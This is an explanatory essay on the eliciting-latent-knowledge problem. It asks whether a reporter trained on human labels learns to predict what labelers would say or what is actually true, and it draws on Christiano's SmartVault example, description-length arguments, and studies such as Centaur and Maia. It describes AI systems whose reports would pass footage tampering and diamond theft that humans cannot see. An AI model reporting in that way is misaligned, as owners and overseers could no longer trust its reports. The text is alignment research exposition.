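# Whether a model of the human labeler is simpler than the intended concept

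## What two things could a learner infer from human labels?

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labeled, such as emails marked as spam or answers marked as correct. A training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The designers hope the system will learn the concept the labelers had in mind and apply it to cases nobody has labeled. But the labels also record what particular people said, so a system can match them either by representing the intended concept or by predicting what the labelers will say. Both give the same outputs when the labelers are right. When the labelers are wrong, a system that learned the concept gives the right answer, while one that learned to predict the labelers repeats their error.

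Which of the two a learner ends up with depends partly on which is simpler, because learning procedures tend to find simple rules among those that fit the data equally well. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In 2021 he argued that a model of the human labeler can be simpler than the intended concept, even though the concept seems simpler when both are put into words. "The diamond is in the room" is shorter than "a human who watched this video would say that the diamond is in the room", which contains it.

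He set out the argument in several posts that year. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he worried that "predict what a human would say" may be easier to learn than "answer questions honestly". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published that December, gave the fullest statement of the argument. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally and uses but leaves out of its ordinary outputs. In the accompanying announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the center said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

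### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues build their discussion around the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The central part of that system is the predictor, a network that takes in the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then checks many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage this second model scores well.

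The search looks for plans that produce good footage, and a plan can do that without keeping the diamond safe. It could let a thief take the stone and leave a replica on the pedestal, or it could feed the camera a false picture. Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow step by step, so the footage is the main evidence. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan and the owner would be in an arms race with his own security system.

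To forecast the footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent whatever produces it. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, and the screen rips a week later. A predictor that correctly forecasts both the false picture and the rip has something in its internal state that corresponds to the screen. This representation of how things are and what will happen is the predictor's world model, and the predictor "knows" about the theft in this sense. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowing. They work with clear cases, in which some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks a fact and the tracking explains why the forecasts are correct.

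To get at this information, the designers add a reporter, a second output branch that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is trained on human answers. People can't reliably answer questions about plans they don't understand, so they label only the cases they are sure of. A weaker AI might operate the vault so that any attempt at tampering is crude enough to see. The designers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

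### Two reporters with the same training score

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the reporter arrives at its answers. Imagine that the predictor's world model stores what is at every position in space. The owner instead thinks in terms of a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One possible reporter finds the diamond in the predictor's model, maps its position to one of the owner's values, and answers accordingly. This is the translator, a fit that reads the answer off the learner's world model and puts it in human terms. Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator, and elsewhere Christiano calls it the intended model.

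Another possible reporter uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor, not the positions, and works out what a person who saw the footage and actions would conclude. This is the labeler model, a fit that predicts what the labeler would say. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, and the earlier posts use the term instrumental model or instrumental policy.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which followed a contest for solutions in early 2022, compares the two on a pair of worlds with identical footage. The table below adds a third case, a theft in plain view. The question in each row is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

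| What happens | What the camera shows | Human answer | Labeler model | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond | Yes | Yes | No |

If the training set contains only cases like the top two rows, the reporters get the same score on every example, so collecting more such cases won't distinguish them. The owner most needs a correct answer in cases like the bottom row, but there are no reliable labels for those cases.

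Christiano (2021), in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, wrote the difference down formally. Let *s* be a course of events as the human conceives of it, *P* the human's prior beliefs about which courses of events are likely, and *O*(*s*) the footage that *s* would produce. Given footage *ω* and a question *q*, an idealized human updates on the footage and answers from the result:

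HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

The AI has a world model of its own, with courses of events *s′*, beliefs *P′* and a footage function *O′*. The intended procedure updates in that model first. It then applies a map *c*, which carries each of the AI's courses of events to the matching human one, and answers from there:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = *ω*)))

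Both formulas end with the same function Answer, which represents what the question means in human terms, but they differ in where the beliefs about the world come from. Christiano compares a real cat in a room with a hacked camera that shows a video of a cat. The map *c* sends the real cat to "real cat" and the hacked camera to "hacked camera". A route that passes through the footage sends both to "real cat", since it retains only the footage and real cats are far more common than hacked cameras. The human has the concept of a hacked camera but lacks evidence of the hack, and would agree with the translator if he learned what had happened.

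In these formulas, fitting the translator requires specifying *c*, while fitting the labeler model requires specifying *P*, the human's beliefs about the world, and *O*, the human's beliefs about how the world shows up on camera.

Christiano and colleagues wrote code for both reporters in a much smaller universe, the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes according to three fixed rules. The predictor in their version holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the cells. The imagined inhabitants see only counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally.

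Suppose the question is whether that object is at a certain place at a certain time. The translator uses a dictionary from objects to cell patterns to look up the exact pattern the object consists of, then adds up the probability of all histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The labeler model turns the histories back into counts, reasons from counts to objects as the inhabitants would, using a theory of how the objects behave, and outputs how confident they would be.

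In the discussion under *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano (2021) argued that imitating people is clearly different from answering honestly, because people can be mistaken or manipulated. His example was a model that outputs "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did enter, took control of the drives with the surveillance logs, and erased the traces. He was replying to a commenter who objected that nothing in the setup separates "real" answers from fake ones, and that any answer people accept as real is ultimately a human answer. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly.

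The commenter replied with a case where "no one" might reasonably mean "no one without authorization". Such ambiguity exists, but it doesn't affect the example, in which an intruder got in and covered his tracks. Christiano and colleagues consider only concrete questions like that one, which a person who saw everything could answer without doubt.

### A way of computing answers

A "human simulator" doesn't have to study its audience and tell it what it likes to hear, though the name suggests this. The labeler model is a function from footage and actions to answers, and a network can compute that function without representing approval, reward or even the existence of a labeler. It may simply contain patterns of inference that resemble human ones, because those patterns reproduce the training answers. It can then be wrong without trying to please anyone, just as a program that reads the temperature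 off a digital display will be wrong when the display freezes.

An owner could therefore look for bad intentions in a reporter, find none, and still have the wrong reporter. The two fits differ in structure, because the translator's answers depend on the part of the world model that represents the diamond, while the labeler model's answers depend on the footage. A reporter that reasoned from the footage in a very unhuman way would have much the same defect.

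The harm doesn't depend on a motive either. Suppose the owner uses the reporter to screen plans, and the search keeps the plans for which the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. If the reporter is a labeler model, every plan that would fool a human passes the screen. The search then again favors tampering whenever a human wouldn't notice it, which is the problem the reporter was meant to solve.

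A labeler model can either learn its own model of people during the reporter's training or reuse the predictor's, since a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already has some model of how people behave. Christiano considers the second option in *A problem and three ideas*, where the concern is that new machinery for translation adds more complexity than reusing an existing human predictor. In the December report, Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the first option. It needs fewer assumptions, and blocking the reporter's access to the predictor's model of people wouldn't stop the reporter from forming its own. The two versions give much the same answers but can differ greatly in complexity, and comparing them requires a measure of complexity.

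### What "simpler" means

The usual measure of simplicity is description length. The description length of a hypothesis *h*, written *L*(*h*), is the number of bits in the shortest specification of *h* in a fixed code, such as a programming language. Lengths differ somewhat from code to code, so a gap of a few bits between two hypotheses means little.

A simplicity prior turns lengths into probabilities. Before seeing any data, it assigns each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−*L*(*h*)). Each extra bit halves the probability, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Data then shift the probabilities according to how well each hypothesis fits. If the labeler model and the translator fit every label equally well, the data can't shift one against the other, and the odds between them stay where the prior put them:

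odds of labeler model to translator = 2^(*L*(translator) − *L*(labeler model))

(Labeling errors break the tie in fit.) In this idealized setting, then, length decides everything.

Description length is best read as a simplified stand-in for whatever preference a real training run has. Another commenter on *A problem and three ideas* pointed out that counting bits makes sense if one picks hypotheses from a finite list and throws out those that fail, but that gradient descent doesn't work this way. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters. Christiano's post treats it as roughly a search for a good fit close to the starting parameters. A reply in the thread noted that penalizing the squared size of the parameters amounts to a bell-curve prior over them. But that prior is over distances in parameter space, and a fit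 with a short description need not be close by.

Most of the dispute depends on the fact that the reporter sits on top of a predictor that already contains a world model *W*. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional description length *L*(*h* | *W*), the number of extra bits needed to specify *h* once *W* is available. Both reporters use the same *W*, so its length doesn't affect the comparison. Christiano counts description length this way in *A problem and three ideas*, using illustrative numbers of bits.

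In a toy example with invented description lengths, the labels are the verdicts of a guard who watches the footage. A model of the vault takes 3,000 bits. A rule that finds the diamond in that model and translates its location into the guard's terms takes another 300 bits. A model of how the guard gets from footage to a verdict takes 5,000 bits.

A learner that starts from scratch needs 3,300 bits for the translator and 5,000 for the labeler model, so the translator is simpler. Suppose instead that the learner starts with a world model that covers the guard as well as the vault, perhaps because he walks through the picture and predicting the footage required predicting him. The labeler model then needs only a pointer, a short specification of, say, 40 bits that picks out "what the guard will say" among the things the world model already represents.

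| What the learner already has | Translator | Labeler model | Simpler fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,300 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| A model of the vault | 300 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| A model of the vault and the guard | 300 bits | 40 bits | Labeler model |

The rows compare the same two hypotheses and differ only in the starting point. In the bottom row, the labeler model is 260 bits simpler, which gives it odds of 2^260 to one under a simplicity prior.

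The ranking can also flip in the other direction. Suppose the guard only checks for a bright spot in the middle of the frame, a rule that takes 200 bits, and the model of the vault has a variable for the diamond's position that takes 50 bits to find and report. For a learner starting from scratch, the labeler model is simpler, at 200 bits against 3,050 for the vault model and translator together. Once the learner has the vault model, the translator is simpler because it adds only 50 bits. Which fit is simpler therefore depends on what the learner already has and how its world model is organized.

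Description length doesn't measure how long a hypothesis takes to run. The rules of the Game of Life fit in three lines, but computing the history of a very large grid can take an enormous number of steps. A lookup table is long to write down but quick to use. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider computation time separately, and the two measures may rank the hypotheses differently. The labeler model has to carry out human-style inference on the footage to answer even one question. The translator may be able to reuse inference that the predictor has already done, so it could be faster even where its description is longer. That advantage isn't guaranteed, because in a world model with 10^13 variables, a translator might have to check a great many of them to find out whether one diamond is in one room.

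## Why might a model of the labeler be the simpler fit?

Christiano's case for the labeler model is about description length, not running time. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), the post that prompted the exchange about the datacenter, presents this case. In its scenario, a model receives video of the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" Each training example consists of a stretch of video, a question, and a person's answer about the period that followed.

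Suppose the model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. The designers want it to mention the blackmail when they ask what will happen to her. A model of the labeler will leave out the blackmail if the labelers wouldn't have found out about it.

### A pointer against a dictionary

Both fits must predict what will happen to Alice before they can answer well. They therefore share a world model and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and differ only in how they turn those conclusions into an answer in English.

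Alice's evening depends on what her boss, her friends and the train crew do, so a world model must forecast people to forecast her evening. Christiano reasoned that a world model good enough for this will also cover the people who answer the training questions, because they live in the same world and typing an answer is a human action like any other. He was especially concerned about systems whose main task already involves predicting people, because they need a detailed human model even if nobody asks them questions.

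With such a world model in place, the labeler model needs only a pointer to the part that represents what gets put in the training set. Evan Hubinger describes the mechanism in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. In his version, the world model supplies some starting facts about the input, a deduction step derives further statements from them, and a final step turns those statements into an answer. For the labeler model, the final step looks for a derived statement of the form "the human answers *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. It can feed the question into the human model as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

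The translator's final step is more involved. It must turn "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" into a statement in the world model's terms, check it against the derived statements, and turn the result back into English. This requires rules for which patterns in the world model count as a train, a home, or traveling from one place to another. Christiano argued that writing out such rules directly means encoding the meaning of natural language, much of which is incompressible detail. He was unsure whether there is a simpler translator that doesn't turn back into a labeler model.

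### A gap of 9,000 bits

Christiano put numbers on the comparison. He supposed that the world model takes *N* bits, with *N* equal to a trillion. The labeler model needs another 1,000 bits to find the human answer in it, and the translator needs another 10,000 bits for its rules about language:

*L*(labeler model) = *N* + 1,000

*L*(translator) = *N* + 10,000

The difference is 9,000 bits, regardless of *N*, so a simplicity prior favors the labeler model by 2^9,000 to one. If some labels are wrong, the labeler model also fits the data better.

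Christiano assumed these figures for concreteness and did not measure them in any system. Their exact size matters little, because the odds against a translator that needed only 3,000 bits would still be 2^2,000 to one. The result depends on which of the two additions is longer, and different assumptions could reverse that.

The gap is also tiny compared with the whole model, since nine thousand bits out of a trillion is less than one part in 100 million. This relative size doesn't matter under an exact simplicity prior, but a difference this small might not affect the outcome of a real training run.

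### Paying for language twice

Christiano attributed the translator's extra complexity to redundancy. A world model that predicts what people say must already represent, in some form, how they use words. It couldn't predict that a witness will say "she took the train" unless something in it connected trains with the word "train". The translator specifies that connection again with its own rules. In Christiano's terms, the translator specifies both humans and language, while the labeler model specifies humans and infers language from them.

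Inferring language from a model of humans takes fewer bits than specifying it separately, but the result also includes everything else that determines what people say, such as ignorance and gullibility. Christiano wanted to specify language first and then infer much of the human model from it, and he designed a training scheme with two output heads to do this. He hoped that a simple model of language use would generalize better than a model of people.

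If the redundancy is real, though, the rules of English are already somewhere in the world model, and the translator might use those instead of its own copy. Its 10,000 bits could then shrink to the size of another pointer.

Hubinger assumed that the translator's final step is longer when nothing else is given, and asked whether having the world model saves all the extra bits. He answered "Maybe", and thought a yes very plausible, because a world model that includes people has to include a lot of information about language. If so, neither fit would be shorter, and something else would have to favor the translator.

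He also described two kinds of human model that would prevent this reuse. One represents people at the level of neurons. Nothing in it corresponds neatly to the meaning of "train", so the translator can't easily look the word up. The labeler model avoids this difficulty because it can simulate the neurons and read off the sentence they produce.

The other human model represents people more abstractly, with an explicit procedure for getting from what they believe to what they say, but that procedure includes human biases. The simplest way for a translator to reuse the procedure is to copy all of it, including the mistakes, and the translator would then behave just like the labeler model. To reuse the procedure without its mistakes, a translator would need a human model in which word meanings are easy to find and separate from the sources of human error.

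Hubinger assumed for the rest of his post that the translator is at a disadvantage, to study remedies, but he didn't show that real learners have either of the unhelpful kinds. Whether the labeler model is simpler therefore depends on how trained networks represent people, which is an open empirical question.

### How short is the pointer?

"What gets put in the training set" is short in English but may not be short in the learner's code, because the pointer has to single out one process inside the world model, along with the people who carry it out and when they do it.

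A rough count suggests that specifying a person and a time takes few bits. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, and picking one second out of a century takes 32, which leaves more than 900 of Christiano's 1,000 bits for everything else. But this estimate depends on the world model having something like an index of people and times. If it stores only the positions of particles, the pointer must first describe what a person is and which movements count as typing an answer.

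The labeler model also has to solve a translation problem, but it only has to locate one kind of event, the recording of an answer, whereas the translator has to locate everything that people might ask about. This difference in scope is the main reason to expect the pointer to be shorter than the translator.

The pointer also has to work after training, when nobody labels the questions. There is then no recorded answer to point to, so it must point to what a person *would* have answered if asked. That requires a world model that can handle hypothetical cases, and it may take extra bits to specify who is answering and how long they get to look at the footage.

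A model of the labeler doesn't need to identify the actual labeler exactly. "What the contractor at this desk would type" and "what an ordinary English speaker would say after watching this" give the same output on most training examples, so the learner can use whichever is shorter.

Christiano's figures also leave a wide margin. Even if the pointer took 9,000 bits, the labeler model would still be simpler by 1,000. His estimate for the translator is less reliable than the one for the pointer, because reusing the human model could remove most of the translator's bits.

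A commenter on another of Christiano's posts pointed out that many different sentences can answer the same question correctly, and a model trained to match human text has to choose the one the human would have used. Predicting that wording takes a fairly good understanding of how the person thinks, so a translator that matches the labels exactly would need part of a human model in addition to its rules about language. Christiano agreed that the translator could be optimal only if the designers did "something clever", such as training on judgments that one answer is clearly worse than another instead of on exact text.

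### Is a "real answer" just a better human answer?

The commenter who questioned whether "real" answers exist, in the exchange about the datacenter break-in, thought the two fits differed only in whether a system imitates human answers directly or indirectly. Indirect imitation might help where people's actual answers differ from those they would give if they were smarter and knew more, but he still considered it imitation.

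If he is right, one could describe the translator as a model of a better-informed labeler. It would predict what a person would say if that person knew everything in the world model. This description sounds almost as short as the original pointer, since it only adds the words "fully informed".

Informing the simulated person about the theft requires translator rules that take the relevant facts from the world model and present them in terms the person understands. Showing the person more footage avoids the translation, but misleading footage could still fool them. So even if every answer is ultimately a human answer, the informed version can still take many more bits to specify than the uninformed one.

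Christiano's reply was mainly about method. He regards algorithms that people can run, and stories about how those algorithms could lead to bad consequences, as fundamental. He treats a concept like "answering honestly" as a heuristic for finding such stories, so researchers can begin without an agreed definition and refine it as they work through cases. He compared this to mathematics, where people first agree on what counts as a valid proof and build shared intuitions afterwards.

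Another participant suspected the disagreement came from the word "honestly" and proposed "appropriately to the best of your knowledge" instead. The original commenter still thought ambiguous categories are too common for the approach to be enough on its own.

Such ambiguity doesn't obviously weaken Christiano's argument about length. If "no one" sometimes means "no unauthorized person", a translator needs extra rules for when each meaning applies. Those rules come from human usage, and the labeler model already includes them because it predicts people who follow them.

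### If the learner has no model of people

A learner that never had to predict people has no existing model of them to reuse. Christiano argued in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that the labeler model might be simpler even then. He imagined a human who thinks in terms of rigid objects and a category "tree", and an AI that represents objects as collections of small parts and classifies plants differently. The translator's map *c* has to group the parts into objects and sort the plants into human categories, while the labeler model needs the human's whole world model.

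The learner doesn't have to specify a whole second world model from scratch, so the gap in length between that model and a map is smaller than it sounds. The human's world model and the AI's describe the same world, so they should lead to roughly the same predictions about ordinary footage. Once the learner has one, it can discard most candidates for the other.

The map *c*, combined with the AI's world model, also mostly determines a human world model. Christiano therefore compared two ways to get a human world model. One is to choose a simple model that agrees with the footage, and the other is to choose a map that happens to produce the right model. He suspected that the first takes fewer bits. People may have formed their own picture of the world by settling on a simple one that predicts well, and if so, a learner that prefers simplicity would tend to find the same picture. He saw no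 similar reason for the right map to be easy to find.

Because both fits end with the same function Answer, the labeler model is no longer simpler in how it handles language, and the comparison depends entirely on the map *c* and the human's beliefs. Christiano doubted the result, writing that the argument "just doesn't feel that solid" and that someone should work through specific examples. He also said he doesn't think human cognition works the way the post describes.

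### Predicting human choices with a language model

Large language models provide a partial test of whether a good model of the world already predicts people. They learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and researchers can measure how much extra training the models need to predict human decisions well.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a system that does this. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only small added components,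 called adapters, that amount to 0.15% of the model's parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood. Lower scores are better because they mean the model gave a higher probability to the choices people actually made. A score of 0.44 means the model gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on a typical trial, and 0.58 means about 56%. They tested the models on participants left out of the training data, and also on experiments with a new cover story, a third option, or an entirely new topic.

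| Test | Centaur | Llama without adapters | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The column for unmodified Llama is the most relevant to Christiano's premise. Without any training on these experiments, Llama predicted new participants' choices almost as well as models that cognitive scientists had designed for particular tasks. It had evidently learned a good deal about how people choose from its training to predict text.

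Centaur also reproduced a human weakness. In one study, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in simple economic games, and they did much worse with the agent. Put in the participants' place, Centaur correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time and the agent's moves 35% of the time.

The 0.15% figure suggests that modeling human choices takes few additional parameters once a large language model is available, but it doesn't show that a pointer takes 1,000 bits. The adapters contain about 105 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they occupy roughly 1.7 billion bits, more than a million times Christiano's figure. This storage size is only an upper limit, since a much shorter specification might produce nearly the same predictions. The adapters also had to serve 160 experiments instead of one labeling task. Christiano's argument is about the difference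 between two lengths, and Centaur gives a loose limit only on the length of the human model. Binz and colleagues didn't train comparable adapters to report what the model represents as true, so their work doesn't limit the other length.

The size of the underlying model also seems to matter. *Centaur* (2024), a preprint of the paper, describes a smaller version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This version predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but was less reliable in unfamiliar ones. This fits the idea that the adapters draw on information about people already in the language model, and that a larger model has more of it.

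### What the adapters may have learned

Several groups have disputed that Centaur models human judgment at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the description of each task from the participant's earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialized models even when the input contained no task description, and it fell behind them on other tasks without the choice history. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in sequences of choices.

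Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. One condition removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time, and a third kept only the participant's key presses. A system that followed the order to output J would have matched people's choices badly. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses.

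Centaur did better with the complete input than in any of these conditions, so it does use the task information to some extent. Liu and Ding also noted that their results don't invalidate the general approach. But someone who tends to repeat the last key press is easy to predict without a model of how they think. A labeler model in the vault has to work out from the footage what a person would conclude, and a score that depends heavily on key-pressing habits is weak evidence that this is simple to do.

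Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limitations. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts choices better than existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments, but argues that the most basic constraints on human cognition don't apply to it, so simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behavior. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. A press report quoted in the ArnoldIT blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) puts its short-term memory at up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for a person.

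Limits like these cause many labeling mistakes. A person who can't keep track of thirty moving objects will mislabel some scenes, and a model without that limit will predict the correct label. Training on the mislabeled scenes could add the limit to the model, but that would make the model of the labeler longer.

Researchers also dispute what the 0.15% means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanisms of cognition and could fit data from any domain, including data that people didn't generate. If so, the small adapters may be enough because large networks are flexible, more than because Llama already contains a model of people. Centaur's success with logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues deliberately excluded from the training data, counts somewhat against this explanation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) urges researchers to examine the training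 data carefully before interpreting such results.

### Chess players and their blunders

Older work on chess shows that a strong world model that doesn't include people can predict them poorly. Chess programs have long played far better than any human, yet *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that playing well and predicting human moves are separate goals. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, existing engines didn't predict human moves very well.

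The researchers therefore built Maia, a customized version of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They trained Maia on human games to predict the move a person would make, good or bad. It matched human moves much more often than the earlier engines did. They could also set it to predict the moves of players at a particular skill level. In a separate task, they predicted when a player was about to blunder.

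An ordinary chess engine is like a learner that has a model of the vault but not of the guard. Its world model covers only the board and contains no player to point to, so the researchers had to supply information about players through human games. Christiano's argument, in its original form, doesn't apply to such a learner because it assumes that the learner already had to predict people in order to predict the world.

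Once Maia had learned from human games, a skill level was enough to select which players it should predict, and choosing among a few levels takes only a few bits. A pointer works the same way in Christiano's argument, where most of the information is in the model and a short addition selects the part to use. Maia also shows that human mistakes can be regular enough for a network to learn, at least in a game with a small board, fixed rules and plentiful records.

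### Simulated people who make too few mistakes

Language models have sometimes failed to reproduce human errors even when researchers asked for human answers. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022, revised 2023), had models play the participants in well-known human studies and compared the results with those from real people. One study asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting temperature of aluminum, which most people have to guess. With newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave the exact answer, 660 degrees Celsius.

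The researchers called this a hyper-accuracy distortion. They didn't find it in the earlier GPT models they tested, and they suggested that training the newer models to be more truthful may have caused it. They warned that a model with a lot of this training may represent people's knowledge of numbers unrealistically.

In these models, the correct fact was evidently easier to produce than a believable human guess, though the pointer argument might lead one to expect the opposite. But the melting point of aluminum is an unusually easy fact to produce, because many texts state it in the words a person would use and the model can repeat it without translating anything. The location of a diamond would have to be translated from an unfamiliar internal code. Aher and colleagues also got their answers by prompting the models, not by training them on human guesses. Training on thousands of guesses,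 as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on human choices, would reward a model for matching what people guessed.

Prompting has another weakness as a way to specify a person. *The Illusion of Intervention*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind researchers, argues that an experiment on simulated participants is really an observational study. In a true experiment, the researcher changes the conditions and keeps the participants comparable. If changing the prompt also changes what kind of person the model simulates, the researcher can't tell which change produced the new answer. A labeler model that depended on a prompt would have the same problem, because a new question might change the simulated labeler as well as the scene.

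Simulating one particular person takes still more information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of 1,052 individuals in the United States, based on their own survey and interview responses. The researchers compared the simulated answers with each person's real ones on social attitudes, personality and economic games. They also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, because people don't fully agree with their own earlier answers, so a simulation shouldn't be expected to match them perfectly.

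As the title states, detailed self-reports made the simulations more accurate. An interview transcript is much longer than the 33 bits that are enough to pick a name from a list of everyone alive, and a world model with no specific information about the person would need a similarly detailed description. A labeler model can often do without that much detail. When the labels come from hundreds of contractors, it can get most of them right by predicting what a typical contractor would say, and it needs to represent an individual only where that person's answers consistently differ from the typical ones.

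## When is the intended concept the simpler fit?

Christiano and colleagues gave an argument that the translator is simpler, based on how complicated people are to model. A labeler model has to specify everything a person uses to get from footage to an answer, including the person's concepts, how those concepts depend on one another, and a method for drawing conclusions from them. A translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's world model. It can leave out how the concepts depend on one another, because the predictor has already inferred what happened.

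If the footage shows an open door and a man leaving with a heavy bag, a guard may decide that the diamond is gone even if he can't see the pedestal. A labeler model needs to include the guard's beliefs about doors, bags and thieves to match his verdict, since any of them could change it. The translator instead finds the diamond in the world model and reports where it is.

Narrow questions make the difference larger. Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for a single kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds, or even for one fixed question. A translator for that question needs only the few variables it concerns. A labeler model still needs the whole human model, because a careful person may draw on anything they know to answer it. (A careless labeler, like the guard who only checks for a bright spot, is easier to imitate.)

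### The cost of the human model

The pointer argument reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that the reporter can reuse a model of the human with almost no added complexity, while the argument for the translator assumes that the reporter has to build its own.

Suppose the questions involve *k* human concepts, each of which takes *t* bits to locate in the world model *W*. Let *H* be the length of a human model built from scratch and *p* the length of a pointer to an existing one. Then, roughly:

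*L*(translator | *W*) = *k* × *t*

*L*(labeler model | *W*) = *H* if the reporter has to build the human model, or *p* if it can reuse one

In the earlier toy example, *t* was 300 bits, *H* was 5,000 and *p* was 40. Suppose the 5,000 bits also cover everything the guard would use to answer other questions. If the reporter has to build this model, the translator is shorter for up to 16 concepts, which take 4,800 bits, and longer for 17 or more. If the reporter can reuse an existing model, the translator is longer even for a single concept, as before. Christiano and colleagues expected *t* to rise as the predictor gets larger, while *H* stays the same.

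Some cases fall in between. If the guard is in the scene, the predictor may already have computed what he is about to say. But the people who label the footage are probably in an office elsewhere, and the predictor can forecast what the camera will show without computing their verdict. The reporter may still benefit from what the predictor has learned about people in general, so the labeler model could take anywhere from 40 to 5,000 bits.

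### The concept of a tree

The comparison also depends on *t*, the complexity of locating one concept. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* that this complexity is often low.

Wentworth began with a case where the intended concept is hard to specify. A model that simulates every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but it has no variable for "tree". To count the trees, someone would have to specify which arrangements of molecules qualify, which Wentworth regards as the hard part. Making the simulation more accurate wouldn't help. Similarly, any sufficiently good model of human beings contains human values, in the sense that it can predict whatever people do because of them, but someone would still have to specify what in the model counts as those values.

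Neural networks trained only to predict often represent the concept "tree" very simply. Researchers have found it in the activity of a single neuron, or in a direction in the combined activity of a few. This happens across different network designs and datasets, so Wentworth looked for an explanation in the concept itself.

He proposed that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of all the information about a thing that matters to other things far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no practical difference to an observer across a field, because random motion in the air between them wipes out the signal. Much less information remains, and it is about the same whichever distant things one considers. A network does better by passing along only this summary because, unlike a full physical simulation, it can't track every molecule.

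Wentworth thought "human" was a natural abstraction in the same way. He was less sure about human values, because they are a property of humans and not an object. He compared them to the branching pattern of a tree, which is one part of the information in the summary. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, end up with a simple representation of human values. He was most unsure how to treat properties of natural abstractions. He also had significant doubt because natural abstraction might be the wrong way to think about the subject. Even then, he thought a simple representation was reasonably likely, since networks have simple representations of many other complicated things.

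A diamond is a physical object like a tree, so Wentworth's main doubt applies less to it than to human values. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect a short translator for the question about the vault.

But a short translator still has to compete with the pointer to the labeler. Even if a simple representation of values exists, Wentworth gave training on human feedback only a 10–20% chance of producing an aligned system, and he thought success would require data within a window of quality that may not exist. One reader objected that a very good predictor would also have a concept of what people *say* about values, and probably several, since different groups say different things. Labels based on what people say would match one of these concepts better than they would match the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if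 he was right about natural abstractions.

His definition supports the objection. What a person says can greatly affect things far away, because other people hear it, write it down and act on it. If networks have simple representations of things with such distant effects, then "what the labeler said" should be easy to locate too.

### When one world model determines another's concepts

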